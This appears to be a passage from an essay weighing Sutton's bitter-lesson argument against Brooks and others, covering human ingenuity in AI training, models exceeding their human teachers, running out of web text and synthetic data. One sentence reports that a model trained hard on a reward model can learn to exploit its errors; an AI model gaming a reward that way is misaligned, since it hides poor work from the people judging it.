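Six days after Sutton's essay appeared, Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that learning systems still need human ingenuity, but in other places, such as collecting and labelling data and designing networks and chips. One of his examples is colour. People know a stop sign is red in almost any light, but stickers had caused a network to mistake one for a speed limit sign. Someone could build in a step that corrects for lighting, or collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn to do so. Brooks thinks the second option builds in just as much knowledge, and he calls ignoring that work "sleight of hand".

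Only some of his examples have held up. He expected that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere in an image would increase the compute needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Vision Transformers later learned most of this from data, and at large scale they needed about as much compute as convolutional networks. But he was right about the work people would move to. They still do all the jobs he named, and building practice environments for sale is a new example.

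The strongest answer to Brooks is that human work produces more when it goes into training data and rewards. An entry in Cyc helped only with questions that involved it, so doubling Cyc's knowledge took roughly twice the typing. An automated grader can score a billion attempts with no further work from its author. AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every human proof it started with, and more compute could have raised that number. Peike Li writes in a blog post that human knowledge "keeps moving upstream" as the layers below it become automatic. In Penedo's project, for example, people went from judging pages to writing instructions for a model that judges them. Brooks can be right that human work never disappears, and Sutton can also be right that the systems that improve are those in which this work doesn't have to grow with the results.

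This answer fails if every new skill needs its own environment, which Patel argues is the case in current practice. A person starting a new job doesn't need a simulated office for each piece of software, so if AI companies were close to a system that learns like a person, they would have little reason to train so many skills in advance. Companies could help settle this by publishing how many hours of expert work each new skill takes and whether that number falls from one model to the next.

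A reader's comment under Brooks's essay suggests building in knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions but not correct ones. A proof checker does exactly this, whereas an example answer also steers the model away from good answers that look different.

### Can a model surpass the people it learned from?

Models have produced results that no person had found, such as the mathematical proofs of 2026. These would be hard to explain if learning from people limited a model to human level. But a model could exceed human level in several ways, and these support different sides of the debate.

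A model trained only to imitate people can modestly outperform them. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a Transformer to predict the moves of chess players rated up to 1000 on Lichess. When it always played its most probable move, it reached a rating of about 1500. This is probably because different players make different mistakes, so the most common move is often better than a typical player's. If 11 people each have a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two moves, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. But the effect disappeared when they trained on players rated up to 1500, whose games were less varied.

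Ratings can go further, because people can recognise things they can't do. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by having a person compare pairs of short video clips. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time, and nobody had to demonstrate a backflip or write a formula for one. Silver and Sutton's ceiling is therefore real, but it depends on what people can judge, which is more than they can do themselves. A model trained too hard on a reward model can also learn to exploit its errors, as DeepSeek found, so it may stop improving before it reaches that ceiling.

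Progress has been strongest where rewards are easy to verify, as Karpathy observes in an April 2026 comment reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. He contrasts code, which a program can check by running tests, with writing. This supports Silver and Sutton's prediction that rewards from outside human judgement would take models beyond human knowledge. It also supports Karpathy and Patel, because the models that made this progress had first learned from human text. Nobody has produced comparable results in open-ended mathematics by reinforcement learning from scratch.

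However, part of this pattern may only reflect how easy it is to recognise a good idea in each field. A new proof is easy to recognise as correct, but a better theory of inflation or a wiser piece of advice could go unnoticed for years. Models might have original ideas in those fields too that no one can tell from plausible mistakes. A fairer test would use a field such as materials science, where proposals have to be verified in a laboratory rather than by a program. If models trained mostly on text and checkable problems regularly proposed materials that outperformed those of human experts, Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the physical world would matter less than he thinks.

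### When the text runs out

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can stretch the supply by repeating text. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as having new text, but the benefit of further repetition eventually fell to zero.

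Paying people to write more would add little to the amount of training data. A million people writing 1,000 words every working day would produce about 330 billion tokens in a year, roughly 2% of the 15 trillion that a large model might use. The value of new human writing therefore has to come from its content, such as recent events or an expert's methods. Rogers wants to reward this kind of contribution.

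Sutton expects language models to lose because the supply of human data is limited. He and Silver wrote in 2025 that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen faster than before, so the slowdown was at least not permanent. Supply could still be a limit, because OpenAI hasn't said how much of the improvement came from new human text, better use of old text or text written by models.

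The industry's main response to the shortage is synthetic data, which is text written by models. Sutton calls it "a big mistake", because any model or simulator is much simpler than the world and its approximations need constant correction. Rogers is also sceptical, since the model that writes the text got its knowledge from people. Sutton wants agents that depend less on people, while Rogers wants people to contribute more.

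Experiments partly support their doubts. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of a model learns mainly from the previous generation's output, rare information disappears first and quality eventually collapses. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text and adding the synthetic text to it can prevent this collapse. Synthetic text that rewords existing text, without adding new facts, can also help a model learn more of the facts already there. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot compared two ways of training its model Kimi K2 on the same set of factual texts. Training on the originals ten times led to a score of 23.8% on a test of factual questions, while training once on each of ten reworded versions led to 28.9%.

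Synthetic data can contain new knowledge when something outside the model checks it. AlphaProof wrote its own 100 million proofs, but the proof checker determined which ones were valid. Silver and Sutton count this as experience. The same applies to code that a model writes and then runs. Sutton's objection is therefore strongest against unchecked text and weak against the data behind the best results in mathematics and programming.

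No program can check a claim about what a new slang word means or whether an apology sounds sincere, because people determine the answer. An agent could still learn such things from experience by talking to people and seeing how they react. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experience and human data are not exact opposites, and point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, much of which involves humans. Rogers worries about who would be affected by an agent's mistakes while it learns. If a company let its customer service agent learn by trial and error, its customers would have to deal with the errors.
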